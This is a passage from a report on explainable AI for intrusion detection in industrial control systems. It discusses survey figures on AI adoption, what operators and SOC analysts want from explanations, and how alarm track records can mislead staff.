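| Using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security | 87.7% | Nozomi Networks |
| AI in use somewhere in operational environments | 70% | Claroty |
| AI used for threat detection and alerting | 33.8% | Nozomi Networks |
| AI used for incident response and triage | 22.2% | Nozomi Networks |
| AI deployed for several OT security functions | 7.9% | Nozomi Networks |
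| AI agents in production for OT security | 5.0% | Nozomi Networks |

The 70% and the 33.8% are compatible, because a plant that uses AI to schedule maintenance counts towards the first figure but not the second. The 87.7% includes organisations that only plan to use AI. The third row is the most relevant to explainable intrusion detection, and suggests that about a third of the organisations surveyed use AI for that purpose. Both surveys may overstate adoption if people interested in AI were more likely to respond.

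SANS, which does not sell detectors, surveyed almost 700 practitioners in 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that 33% were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies in real time, and that 68% said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at serious risk. Losing experienced staff makes explanations more important but also less likely to work, because those who remain have less knowledge, such as which valve sticks in winter, against which to check the AI.

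Only 13% of respondents claimed full visibility of an attack across their IT and OT systems. Zorz reports that dedicated OT detection platforms, which may or may not use AI, detected 38% of incidents, more than any other method. Respondents caught 41% of incidents within a day, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025. An explanation can't help with an incident that no detector flagged, so many plants may gain more from additional sensors and better coverage than from clearer alarms.

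Leaders also answer differently from practitioners. Every leader in the SANS survey expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of the IT systems, while 40% of practitioners did not know whether they could run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours. The sample of leaders was smaller and the questions differed. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat Claroty's respondents, who all make or influence purchasing decisions, as representative of operators.

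In a separate survey on AI in security generally, SANS found that practitioners worried most about transparency (40%) and how well vendors' AI works (38%). Leaders most often named how well the AI works and how vendors handle data (both 42%). If this pattern holds in OT, the people who negotiate contracts may not demand the explanations their staff want. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners.

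Other surveys point to a shortage of skills and rules for using AI. PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights* surveyed 816 leaders in industrial companies and found that lack of knowledge and lack of skills were the two main barriers to using AI for cyber defence. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic, a security software company, warns that without such a workflow, confident, well-formatted output may go unchallenged. The experiments on persuasive explanations make this plausible, but a survey of tool use cannot show how often it happens.

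Nozomi Networks reports that only 11.9% of respondents to the Takepoint survey had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or operations. This is the most worrying figure for automated response, because without such a map, software cannot reliably predict how isolating a controller would affect the pump it controls.

### What people ask for and what attributions supply

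The studies of control systems and SOCs used different questions, but the requests overlap a good deal:

| Request | Control system staff | SOC staff | What an attribution supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the fault | A list of suspect components with few misses | What triggered the alert and which systems are involved | A ranking of inputs, which is often wrong |
| Context | How components relate, and control system logs | Network layout, sensor position and similar past cases | Only the inputs that the model uses |
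| Confidence | Low error rates before they would trust a model | The past performance of the signature or model | Scores for influence, not the chance that the alarm is real |
| Next step | Tests to run and procedures to consult | An alert they can act on | A place to start looking |
| Understanding of the model | Transparency, shown in a pilot | Global explanations | A partial answer, if developers combine many cases |

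Attribution methods are most directly useful for locating a problem, which matters more to an operator with 50 physical components than to an analyst whose alert already includes the addresses of both machines. But even a perfect attribution would leave most of the questions in the table unanswered. Two survey participants complained that alerts lacked the data and context needed to trace a cause, and others wanted to combine attributions with logs from the control system.

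A more complete alert for the tank might add that the inflow meter and the pump status both contradict the level reading, that a contractor logged in ten minutes earlier, and that the procedure for a suspect level sensor starts with checking the gauge on the tank. The first item concerns the process model, but the second requires access logs and the third requires a link to the plant's manual.

These are stated preferences, and people do not always use what they ask for. The Oslo interviewees and the seven survey participants judged prepared examples, with no queue of alerts and no wrong alarm to overrule. At Sandia, analysts with a real queue rarely opened the explanations they had. In the *ContextBuddy* experiment, participants gave the highest trust score to one interface but made more mistakes with it than with the AI's selection of features. A utility should test these requests, for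 example by adding past cases to half of its alarms and comparing how accurately and quickly staff resolve each half.

Some of the information practitioners request could also mislead them. Analysts want to know how often a model has been right, but at a plant that has never had an attack, the record for one type of alarm might read "0 of 60 were attacks". An operator could easily conclude that the next alarm is false too. Yet even if one such alarm in a hundred were a real attack, 60 alarms in a row would include no attacks more than half the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). The record would be more useful if it also counted the alarms that led staff to a broken sensor or a stuck valve, because those faults are common enough to show whether the detector's alarms are worth investigating.
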